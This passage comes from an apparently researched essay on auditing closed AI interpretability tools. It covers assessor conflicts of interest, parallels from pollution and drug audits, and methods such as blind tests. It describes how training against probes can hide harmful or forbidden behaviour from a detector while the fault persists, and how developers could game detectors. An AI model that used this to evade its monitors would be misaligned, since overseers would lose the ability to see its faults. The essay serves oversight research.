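Contract work of this kind could make OpenAI's models safer. But when an engineer helps to fix a building, the city would normally want somebody else to certify it. Similarly, if Goodfire's platform finds a fault during training and OpenAI retrains the model until the platform no longer finds it, Goodfire will be poorly placed to judge whether the fault has gone, because it would be assessing its own repair with the same tool that guided the repair.

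OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops a person from assessing a company soon after working there, or from taking a job there soon after assessing it. Such a rule applies to individual employees, so it would also need to cover deals between companies to address a takeover of the assessor, which can make all its shareholders rich at once.

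### The dispute over access

Many of the programme's critics worry less about money than about how little the assessors can see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

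Employees may have other reasons to keep quiet. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

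OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

The disagreement sharpened in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said talks were continuing. Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.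 EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

The dispute can also be read more favourably. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Within three weeks of the announcement, the public knew that Apollo considered its access too narrow. Transluce was equally open in November, when it wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. A report that states its limits this clearly is less likely to give false reassurance, even if it can't settle the question people most want answered.

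Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access goes further than OpenAI's pilots, but Altman's promise in September also went further than those pilots. In practice, METR's reviews of Anthropic's models this autumn relied on API access and information from Anthropic. METR still published unwelcome findings. NPR reports that one of its assessments, on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, led to calls for new regulation. An outside evaluator can therefore sometimes reach important conclusions with modest access, but it could not check a white-box finding with that access.

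### Four conflicts of interest

The word "conflict" covers several situations that affect different parts of the evidence.

| Conflict | What the interested party can influence |
|---|---|
| A developer judges its own model | Which transcripts to analyse, how strong a signal must be to count, which results go into the system card |
| A vendor judges its own tool | Which models and faults to test it on, which rival methods to compare it with, whether to publish error rates |
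| The assessed company pays the assessor | The scope and depth of the work, the wording of the conclusions, whether the same assessor returns |
| The assessor hopes for future sales or a takeover | Which leads to pursue, how bluntly to report them, whether to recommend its own product |

Nobody has to lie for these choices to matter. Take the invented detector from the discussion of error rates, which catches 90% of faulty models and whose clean result cut a 10% risk of a fault to about 1.1%. Now suppose the developer runs the detector with five different settings and reports only the cleanest result. If the settings fail independently of one another, the chance that a faulty model gets at least one clean result is

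1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A sound model almost always gets at least one clean result, so the reported result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.41 and reduces the risk only to 4.4%, even though no run was falsified and the detector is as accurate as before. Real settings would share many of their failures, which would make the effect of selecting a result smaller, but a regulator who sees one result can't tell how many others there were. The developer can remove this doubt by choosing the settings before seeing any results and recording the choice with the auditor.

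Vendors can make a tool look good by choosing what to compare it with. On AuditBench, for example, several prompting methods did much better than Goodfire's published sparse autoencoders. A vendor that compared its tool only with other white-box tools would not have to report such a result.

Goodfire has more than one of these conflicts at OpenAI, because it has reasons both to present its platform as accurate and to keep a potential customer or buyer happy. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire might create an opposing incentive, since Anthropic could gain if a rival's models looked unsafe. Nobody outside the companies knows how strong each incentive is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

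An assessor that takes no money can also depend on the company it assesses for access. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, and OpenAI decides how much access it gets. For a research group, access to unreleased models may be worth more than a fee. Apollo's public complaint in December suggests that such an assessor can still speak out, though doing so may hurt it in later negotiations.

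### What happens when firms pay their auditors

The best evidence that payment affects audits comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, much as AI developers do under the White House Accord.

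Working with the state regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The control group kept the existing system. For the other group, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, which is called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

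Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, while the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer expect a clean report.

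Auditors who worked for factories in both groups reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so incompetence can't explain the false readings. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because the researchers introduced them together.

The comparison with AI has limits. Measuring particulates is routine, and an auditor who writes down a false number knows it. An interpretability researcher has to interpret ambiguous features, so bias could affect the result without anyone noticing. Back-checks are also much harder when no second team can run the tool. But AI assessors work in public, and concern for their reputations probably restrains them more than it did the auditors in Gujarat.

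### What happens when makers sponsor studies

Medicine offers a closer parallel to a vendor that tests its own tool. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

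The bias may come from choices that the standard checks for bias don't cover, such as the dose of a competing drug. Sloppy methods did not seem to be the cause, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on those checks and were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who was getting which treatment.

Trials of antipsychotic drugs are an example. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotics directly with each other. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. As the title suggests, each drug could beat its rival when its own maker paid for the trial. Heres and colleagues identified doses, the choice of patients, statistical methods and the wording of results as possible sources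 of bias.

An interpretability vendor makes similar choices when it picks the models, faults and competing methods for a test. An auditor who confirms that the vendor ran its benchmark correctly could therefore miss the bias, as the standard checks did in medicine. It would be more useful to ask who chose the benchmark and whether the vendor tried others.

These averages do not show whether a particular study is wrong. Companies may also sponsor trials mainly for drugs that already look promising, which would produce some of the difference even without bias.

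### Will developers pay for tools that find faults?

Who pays also affects which tools exist. The economists Lambin and Raizonville have modelled firms that invest in explainability while facing audits, a setting that creates an incentive problem.

A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a serious hidden fault. For $2 million, it can build a tool that would find the fault 90% of the time. Finding it would mean a delay that costs $50 million. Leaving it in place would cost the developer $30 million on average, taking into account the chance that nobody ever notices. The developer's expected gain from the tool is

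0.10 × 0.90 × ($30 million − $50 million) − $2 million = −$3.8 million

so a developer that cared only about money would not build it. Now suppose an outside auditor would find half of the faults that remain, and the penalty for each is $100 million. An undetected fault then costs the developer $80 million on average, and the expected gain rises to

0.10 × 0.90 × ($80 million − $50 million) − $2 million = $0.7 million

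When the developer builds the tool, whether it helps reveal faults depends on two conditions that regulators control. The auditor must be able to find faults without the developer's help, and the penalty must be much lower for faults that the developer finds and reports itself. If the penalty were the same, the developer would have less reason to look for faults and might prefer a tool that produces reassuring explanations. Regulators who treat every worrying white-box finding as a violation could therefore reduce the number of such findings without reducing the number of faults.

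### The case for trusting the makers

People who build a tool usually understand its weaknesses best. Draeger's own expert found the most serious error in the company's breath tester. Anthropic's researchers reported that their natural language autoencoder produces false claims, a problem outsiders might have taken much longer to discover. Excluding developers and vendors from testing their own tools would waste a lot of knowledge.

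Makers also have commercial reasons to be accurate. Goodfire's customers want to fix their models, and they may stop paying for a platform that reports faults that don't exist. This pressure is much weaker for missed faults, because a customer who receives a clean result may never find out that it was wrong.

A stronger version of the argument is that a developer's interest in a tool does not prove the tool wrong. If independent testers plant 30 faults and the developer's tool catches 27, the developer's motives don't change that count. The appeals court that admitted STRmix in *Gissantaner* took a similar view of validation studies written by the program's developers. Independent evaluators also have an interest in their findings, since they may get more attention and funding if they report alarming results.

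I think this argument is right about evidence that others can check, but it doesn't help much with closed tools.

When nobody else can rerun an analysis, readers have to rely on the maker's choice of cases and settings, which the maker's interests can influence. It also matters whether the finding favors the maker. Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that its model had hidden a rule violation, so its interest is no reason to doubt that report. It had a lot to gain from the conclusion that the model had no coherent misaligned goals.

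### Changing who pays and who chooses

The Gujarat reforms suggest how AI audits could work. Developers would pay into a common fund, from which a public body would pay assessors a fixed fee. That body would also assign the assessors, so a developer could not replace one that reported bad news. A second team could repeat a random sample of the interpretability analyses on the developer's premises. Part of the assessors' pay could depend on how well they do on models with planted faults, where the correct answer is known.

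Random assignment needs more assessors than now exist. OpenAI named four. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would bar Goodfire from assessing Anthropic because of the investment, and probably OpenAI because of the takeover talks. A new team also needs weeks to learn a developer's systems, so frequent rotation would be expensive. A regulator could start by assigning only the back-checks at random, which would take far fewer people.

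The idea also faces political resistance. Faisal reports that OpenAI opposes publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. This is a reasonable objection to officials running the evaluations themselves, but a weaker one to a public body that only collects fees and assigns qualified outsiders, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

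Disclosure is cheaper and could start immediately. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Every assessor could also publish its fees, its investors, any past or current talks about a sale, and the requests the developer refused. Readers would then know that a finding may be biased, but they wouldn't know by how much, and disclosure wouldn't give them a better finding.

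A regulator could also require a tool vendor that assesses a developer to agree not to negotiate its own sale to that developer during the assessment or for a year or two afterwards. The rule would have a real drawback, since a startup might turn down audit work to keep a multibillion-dollar sale possible. Vendors that expect such a sale could still provide the tool and help others use it, while an assessor with no stake in either company chose the cases and wrote the report.

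## Are there good reasons to keep a tool closed?

The three main reasons to keep an interpretability tool closed are that rivals could copy it, it could expose the model it analyzes, and developers or attackers could learn to evade it. Each can justify withholding something from the public, but none is a good reason to hide the tool's test results from a regulator. The risk of evasion is mostly a reason for auditors to keep secrets from developers.

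### Protecting the investment

A vendor may spend years finding out which methods work, and a rival that could read the results would skip the failed attempts. If rivals could copy every new tool immediately, investors might fund fewer tools, and overseers could end up with open tools that are worse than the closed ones they would otherwise have had.

Patents, licences and paid access protect only part of this investment. A patent can stop rivals from using a published method, but only if its owner notices the copying, which is hard when a rival uses the method inside its own training runs. Copyright covers the code but not a newly written program that does the same thing, and a licence binds only those who accept it. Paid access hides the code, but a customer could collect the tool's outputs and train a cheaper imitation on them. If a vendor publishes everything, none of these protects know-how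 such as which layer to read, how to prepare the data, and what failed.

But a vendor can publish a lot without giving that away. Goodfire has released papers on reducing hallucinations, tracing bad behaviour to training data, and models' awareness of being tested. It sells customers the same platform it uses for its own research. After publishing a series of results, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The Information reported that OpenAI later explored a takeover that would have valued Goodfire at more than $5 billion.

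Goodfire is one company in an investment boom, and investors may have been paying mainly for what it kept private. Still, publishing methods didn't stop it from raising money. Goodfire also benefits from other people's openness. Ai2, a research institute that releases its models and training data, describes how Goodfire used the institute's open training system to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

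The commercial argument is weakest for error rates, which regulators need most. A rival that learns a tool misses 12% of planted faults is no closer to building it. Publishing the figure might lose the vendor some sales, but only because customers would know more about what they were buying.

### Protecting the model

A tool built for a frontier model can contain information about that model. How much depends on the kind of tool.

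A natural language autoencoder is the most sensitive tool to publish, because both halves start as copies of the model under study. Publishing the one Anthropic trained for Claude could give away much of what a thief would want from Claude's weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reveals less because it can't generate text, but the texts people use to label its features may come from private training data or users' conversations. A probe may be only a single list of numbers, which is useless without the model's activations.

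Disclosing probes that work as live safeguards, such as the classifiers OpenAI uses on some of its models, requires more care. An attacker who knew exactly what such a classifier detects and how strong a signal triggers it could look for requests that stay below the threshold.

None of this applies to the code that trains a tool, which is usually general enough to work on many models. That is why Anthropic could publish its autoencoder training code while keeping the versions for Claude private. The security argument therefore supports withholding some trained tools, but not withholding descriptions of how they work or how often they fail.

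A developer can keep a tool closed and still give a regulator access to it. The regulator can run the tool on the developer's premises without taking a copy away. OpenAI already has a protocol for giving its embedded assessors a secure, on-site environment.

### Keeping a detector from being gamed

Training can remove the sign of a fault that a detector relies on without removing the fault itself. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, showed this with two small language models that readily answered harmful requests. They trained the models against a fixed probe for harmfulness. The training penalty fell to zero, so the probe no longer detected a problem, but the models still scored above 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale of how far they help with harmful requests.

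The same thing can happen by accident, even if nobody trains on the detector's score. Take the invented detector from earlier, which catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Suppose it finds a fault, and the developer retrains the model from an earlier version. Each attempt has a 30% chance of removing the fault, and the developer keeps trying until the detector finds nothing. If the detector's misses are independent from one attempt to the next, the chance that the model is still faulty is

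(0.7 × 0.10) / (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 19%

A regulator who started from a 10% risk and saw only the final clean result would put the chance of a fault at 1.1%. If a second detector with the same error rates also found nothing, the 19% could fall to about 2.3%, but only if the second detector's errors were independent of the first's and it had not been used in the retraining.

Hiding the detector from the public would not have prevented any of this, because the developer trains the model and already has the detector. Secrecy helps against outsiders who craft requests to get past a live safeguard, or who retrain an open model to pass a known test. But for a closed frontier model, employees of the developer keeping the tool secret are the people best placed to game it.

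To prevent gaming, an auditor needs to hide something from the developer, and test cases are a better choice than code. A developer that knows an auditor will use a probe for deception still doesn't know which situations the auditor will test or which faults the auditor will plant in copies of the model. Publishing the code also lets other researchers find out how easily the probe fails before anyone relies on it.

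However, once an auditor runs secret test cases on a developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them, so the auditor needs a steady supply of new ones.

### Training with interpretability tools

Some researchers want to use interpretability during training. Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, made the case for this in February 2026 in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He describes current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust something and try again. He wants tools that show what a model would learn from each example, so that the developer can choose what the model keeps. In his example, a model trains on maths written in the voice of a pirate. By default it learns both the maths and the pirate talk, but the developer could keep only the maths.

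Critics object that a signal used to shape a model loses its value as a check on it. Penalising a model whenever a probe detects deception rewards honesty, but it also rewards deception that the probe can't detect. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Mowshowitz has called this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique".

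*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some training methods might reduce misalignment much faster than they reduce interpretability. McGrath acknowledges "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, while a final test could use slower ones, such as AI investigators and activation oracles. He calls all such solutions hypothetical for now. He also notes that tools that share an assumption about how models store information could fail together. Activation oracles would also need to become more accurate before they could be used for the final test.

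Experiments since then have supported parts of both positions. Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), an earlier experiment, found that the probe's target stayed detectable when its models learned from preferences between answers, but not when they learned by imitating examples.

When Libon and colleagues kept updating the probe during training, harmful answers fell sharply, and probes fitted afterwards could still detect harmfulness about as well as before. But the models rarely refused outright, and they often produced disrupted text or reinterpreted the request. For example, one model that was asked how to make a bomb gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish".

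Goodfire's researchers went further in November. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a number puzzle whose answer was in a file the model had been told not to open. Ordinary training raised the share of runs in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100%. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score from the reward, the model almost stopped opening it.

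The original probe initially recognised forbidden actions with an accuracy of 0.98. When training had acted directly on the activations that the probe read, its accuracy fell to 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the score had affected only the reward, accuracy stayed at 0.87–0.90. In every case, a newly fitted probe reached 0.97–0.98.

The result was worse in a longer run on harmful answers. After 400 updates that acted directly on the activations, the original probe ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones more often than not. New probes still worked, but an auditor who kept using the original would have done worse than chance.

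Refitting may not always be enough. In a tiny artificial network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly located and removed an unwanted piece of information. When they did this often, simple probes could detect almost none of it, but the network still used it, and a more complex probe could recover it almost perfectly. They leave open whether their mostly favourable results will hold for frontier models.

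The critics are therefore right about the original probe, at least when training acts directly on what it reads. Results in small models support McGrath's hope that other tools will still work, for properties that researchers could label in advance. Refitting a probe requires labelled examples and access to the new model's activations. An auditor could not refit a probe for a hidden objective that nobody has identified, because there are no labelled examples of it.

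Whether a developer publishes its testing tools has little to do with whether it trains on them, since it could keep published tools out of training or train on secret ones. A regulator should ask which tools influenced the model, including through decisions to retrain it, and which tools the developer had never used on the model before the final test.

### The case for publishing evidence

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In a field with settled methods, readers can accept a certificate that somebody followed them. Research on loss of control has no such methods, so readers who see only a verdict have to trust the investigator's judgement on unsolved scientific questions.

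She expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from one another, since rivals find it hard to share detailed information privately. She writes that researchers at AI companies already study other companies' system cards for practical ideas, but the cards seldom contain enough detail. Second, outside scientists, who gain less from fast development, could help set standards. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire an overly friendly one.

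Cotra's argument applies well to closed interpretability tools. If a developer says only that a tool found no hidden goals, other scientists have almost nothing to examine. A list of the cases, readings, settings and failures would let them disagree. But Cotra accepts redactions for intellectual property, and METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report without releasing its prompts or code. She is asking for evidence, and a developer could provide much of it while keeping its software private.

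Work that others can check also gets corrected. Libon and colleagues released their code and trained models in September 2026, and concluded that training against probes need not undermine oversight. By November, Fel and colleagues had revisited the same setting and qualified that conclusion. They found that new probes worked, but the original one had become unreliable. An auditor who read only the first paper might have kept using the old probe. Goodfire has an interest in the second result too, since it wants to use interpretability in training, but it also published its code.

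Publishing lets outsiders challenge a vendor's claims, and lets readers weigh their objections, even when the dispute is more about interpretation than data. In a post, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had misread apparent complexity in neural networks. For example, he thought a neuron in an old image model that seemed to respond to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape common to both. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considered the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said it gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

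Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, warns that restricted access makes interpretability "shallow for outsiders and deep for insiders". Outside researchers drop questions they can't study without access to a model's internals, so the companies that build the models also become the main authorities on how those models work. Open tools only partly solve this problem if the models stay closed.

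### What to withhold, and from whom

A sensible policy would treat the parts of a tool separately:

| Item | The public | The regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates, test conditions and failed tests | Should see them | Should see the full records |
| Description of the method | Should see enough to criticise it | Should see all of it |
| Training code | Could wait, if rivals would gain from it | Should have access |
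| Trained probe or SAE for a closed model | May not see it if it guards a live safeguard or reveals private text | Should be able to run it |
| Natural language autoencoder for a closed model | Should not receive the weights | Should be able to run it on a secure site |
| Auditor's unused test cases | Should not see them | Should keep them from the developer |

Companies already share some information this way. Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* describes an independent audit of the company's security, with a public summary and a full report on request. The audit covers how Goodfire protects its partners' information, not whether its tools are accurate, but a vendor could release accuracy tests in the same two forms.

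Regulators don't sell interpretability tools, so a developer has little commercial reason to keep its tools closed to them. Some risk remains, because officials may later work for a rival, an agency may hire experts who already do, and public-records laws might force the agency to release what it holds. These are reasons to limit who sees the code and to exclude people with conflicts of interest. A developer could also reasonably refuse to send its trained tools to an agency with poor security, provided it let the agency's staff use them on site.

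The gaming argument doesn't justify a developer withholding a tool from a regulator that doesn't train models. However, the risk of gaming is a reason for the regulator to withhold its test cases from the developer, and perhaps to keep one detector that the developer has never run.

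## How can a closed tool be validated without being published?

Other industries rely on closed software for safety decisions. Their regulators usually ask the user for evidence that the software works for a stated purpose instead of requiring the vendor to publish it. An AI regulator could do the same for interpretability tools, using secret test cases and secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets. The main obstacle is that AI models change every few months, so the evidence can be out of date by the time anyone collects it.

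### Aviation: what could the tool get wrong?

Companies that write aircraft software use other software to generate and check their code. They don't have to trust a tool if a person verifies its output. If they rely on the output unchecked, they have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that job, as the tool vendor Rapita Systems explains.

The usual procedure is DO-330, an industry standard from 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises it as one acceptable method in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The required level of scrutiny runs from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. It depends on how critical the aircraft software is, from A (most critical) to D, and on what the tool could get wrong. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out the levels:

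| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the company uses its result to skip other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other work still done | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The same interpretability tool could fall into any of these rows. If a developer uses it to decide how to retrain a model, as OpenAI may do with Goodfire's platform, the tool could introduce a fault and would need the strictest scrutiny. If a clean result lets the developer shorten its behavioural tests, the second row applies. If the developer runs all its other tests whatever the result, the tool would need only the lightest qualification.

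However, aviation can be lenient towards tools that miss errors because other checks will probably catch them. A model with a hidden goal might pass all the behavioural tests, so an AI regulator should be much stricter about misses. DO-330 allows this because it is not specific to aircraft. AdaCore, another tool vendor, explains that each field that adopts the standard defines its own criteria and levels.

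A company that follows the FAA's guidance has to show the agency a tool's qualification data on request, so the evidence can stay confidential. If the tool or its operating environment changes, the company has to analyse the effects and may have to verify the tool again. For an interpretability tool, the environment includes the model it analyses.

### Banking: the buyer has to test it too

Banks buy statistical models from vendors for tasks such as estimating how many borrowers will default. The OCC (2011), which supervises national banks, wrote guidance with the Federal Reserve telling banks to ask vendors for test results, an explanation of the model's design and a clear account of its limitations. Banks also had to validate their own use of the model. If the vendor withheld the code, banks could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output responds) and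 on comparisons with other models.

US regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle that a bank should validate a vendor's model even without its code, data or method. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use those systems. The guidance suggests "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model's design but gives no method for validating those measures.

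Under the banking approach, a developer that bought Goodfire's Silico would have to test the platform on its own model rather than rely only on Goodfire's tests. For example, it could reword prompts to see whether the findings change, and compare the results with those of a simple probe.

Banks can compare the vendor's predictions with what happened because they eventually find out who defaulted, but a developer may never find out whether its model deceived a user.

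### Medicine: approval for one use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualifies biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease or of a treatment's effects, for use in drug development. It qualifies each one only for a "context of use", a statement of its purpose and the conditions for using it. The FDA's *Context of Use Transcript* gives the example of total kidney volume, which researchers may use, along with age and kidney function, to choose patients for trials on an inherited kidney disease. That qualification doesn't cover using kidney volume to show that a drug works. The FDA can begin with a limited context and expand it as evidence accumulates.

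An AI regulator could similarly qualify a probe for choosing which coding transcripts a person reads. This would take much less evidence than qualifying it to show that a model does not deceive, because if the probe misses a transcript, the reviewer is no worse off than with random selection, as long as some of the reading remains random.

The FDA also separates the biomarker from the product that measures it. According to the FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program*, drug companies may use any validated test that measures the biomarker about as well as the original test. If an AI regulator similarly separated a particular kind of reading from the tool that produces it, closed and open tools could compete to supply that reading.

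The closest precedent for a closed interpretability tool is AIM-NASH, an AI system from PathAI that scores liver biopsies in clinical trials. The FDA (2025) qualified it after studies showed that pathologists using it agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. A pathologist still has to review each image and accept or reject the scores. The EU's medicines regulator, EMA, also qualified the tool, but only in a "locked" version that PathAI may not modify. Major changes may require a new qualification.

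PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023) reproduces the EU regulator's questions, several of which could also be put to an interpretability vendor. Some early stages of scarring made up only 4–8% of the training data, so the regulator asked for separate results for each score, because a good average can hide poor results on rare cases. It also objected to PathAI excluding slides with missing readings. PathAI redid the analysis, in one version assuming that every missing AI score was as wrong as possible and every missing human score was right. The tool still met the required standard on all but one measure in one dataset.

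The regulator also asked what would happen if many small changes added up to a large one. PathAI accepted that this could require some revalidation and said the pathologists using the tool would help evaluate such changes. This is a reasonable answer for biopsies, where a pathologist can examine the slide the tool analyzed. But someone reading a transcript often can't tell whether a probe has correctly identified the model's intentions.

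### Models change faster than regulators work

The FDA qualified AIM-NASH in December 2025, almost six years after PathAI first met with the agency about it in January 2020. Biomarker qualification has also been slow. Pagliarulo (2025), in *Sluggish biomarker program offers FDA opportunity for reform*, reports that the FDA had qualified only eight biomarkers through its programme, the latest in 2018. Applicants took a median of more than two and a half years to prepare their plans, and the FDA's median review times were more than double its targets.

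Anthropic released four Mythos models between April and November 2026. At the FDA's pace, a tool validated on the first would be approved many model generations too late. Unlike the livers a pathologist examines, AI models change a lot from year to year and may behave differently when examined.

An AI regulator could save time by approving the test procedure once and having testers repeat only the measurements for each new model. The procedure would specify the kinds of fault to plant, the number of cases and the pass mark. This would work only if testers had access arranged in advance and could repeat the measurements within weeks.

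### What kind of access do testers need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box access from several other forms. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

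The most useful access for validating a closed tool may be what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any process on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. The auditor can then apply an interpretability tool to the model or plant a fault in it by further training. The auditor would still need outside-the-box access to learn how the vendor built the tool and which tests it failed.

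Evaluators also need to keep their test cases from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. An evaluator could work at the developer's site on a computer that the developer's staff can't read, and leave with only the results.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred on-site evaluations but considered them not feasible at the time. They recommended combining secure hardware, physical controls and confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's on-site arrangements for embedded assessors suggest that the practical obstacles are now smaller, at least at that company.

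### Confidential code review

A regulator could let experts examine a tool under a protective order like the one the New Jersey court required in *Pickett*. The experts would need the trained probe, the code that selects transcripts and activations, the thresholds and the change log. They would first build the tool from the code and check that it gives the same results as the version the developer used. Then they could look for filters or settings that hide weak signals, and test each one with inputs chosen to trigger it.

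A confidential code review by experts can show that the software runs the way the vendor describes, but not that the numbers learned in training detect deception. Because readers of the final report can't see the code, they also have to trust the experts.

### Blind tests and second versions

In a blind test, an independent tester plants faults in some copies of a model, leaves others sound, and records which are which. The tester then runs a frozen version of the tool, supplied by the vendor, on the copies. Nobody at the vendor or developer learns which copies are faulty until the tool's results are final.

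A blind test measures how often the tool misses planted faults and how often it flags fault-free copies of the model, without disclosing the tool's code. It doesn't show whether natural faults are harder to detect. The tester also has to check that each planted fault is really there, because if the model failed to learn it, a good tool would appear to have missed it.

A second team can also build its own version of the tool from the vendor's written description, without seeing the code. Both teams then analyse the same model. If their results match, the finding is unlikely to come from a bug in one program, and the description is complete enough for others to use. But both versions could share a flaw in the method. The OCC's 2011 guidance warned banks of this risk when they compare models, because a close match could give "a false degree of comfort".

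Disagreement is harder to interpret, because two probes can differ just because they started training from different random numbers. The vendor should first train its own tool several times. If the second team's version differs from the vendor's no more than the vendor's versions differ from one another, the disagreement is better evidence of instability in the method than of errors in either team's code.

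### Testing on fully open models

A vendor can also show what its methods can do on a model whose whole history is public. Goodfire did this with Olmo 3, a language model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes the model's training data, training recipes and intermediate versions, along with a standard set of tests.

Goodfire developed a method for predicting, before the full training run, which behaviours a model will pick up more strongly from preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Preference training made Olmo more capable overall but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this to pairs in which the preferred response encouraged the model to comply and the rejected one discouraged it. It then tested changes meant to reduce the problem without losing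 the other gains.

The method also found a change nobody had thought to test for. Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The example is silly, but auditors want interpretability tools that can find unexpected changes.

These faults arose in ordinary training, so they avoid the main weakness of planted faults. Researchers can still test an explanation by changing the suspect data, retraining the model and checking whether its behaviour changes. Anyone with enough computing power, including Goodfire's critics, can repeat the work.

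The evidence is limited because Ai2's account promotes its own open models and Goodfire chose what to study. The experiments also test claims about which training examples caused a behaviour, not whether a model is deceiving someone. A method that works on Olmo may fail on a much larger closed model. An auditor could use open models to reject weak tools with little effort, then test the remaining ones on the developer's model.

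### Secure hardware

Even a well-tested tool is no help if the developer runs a different version, or runs it on a different model. Some chips can rule this out with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter while a program is running.

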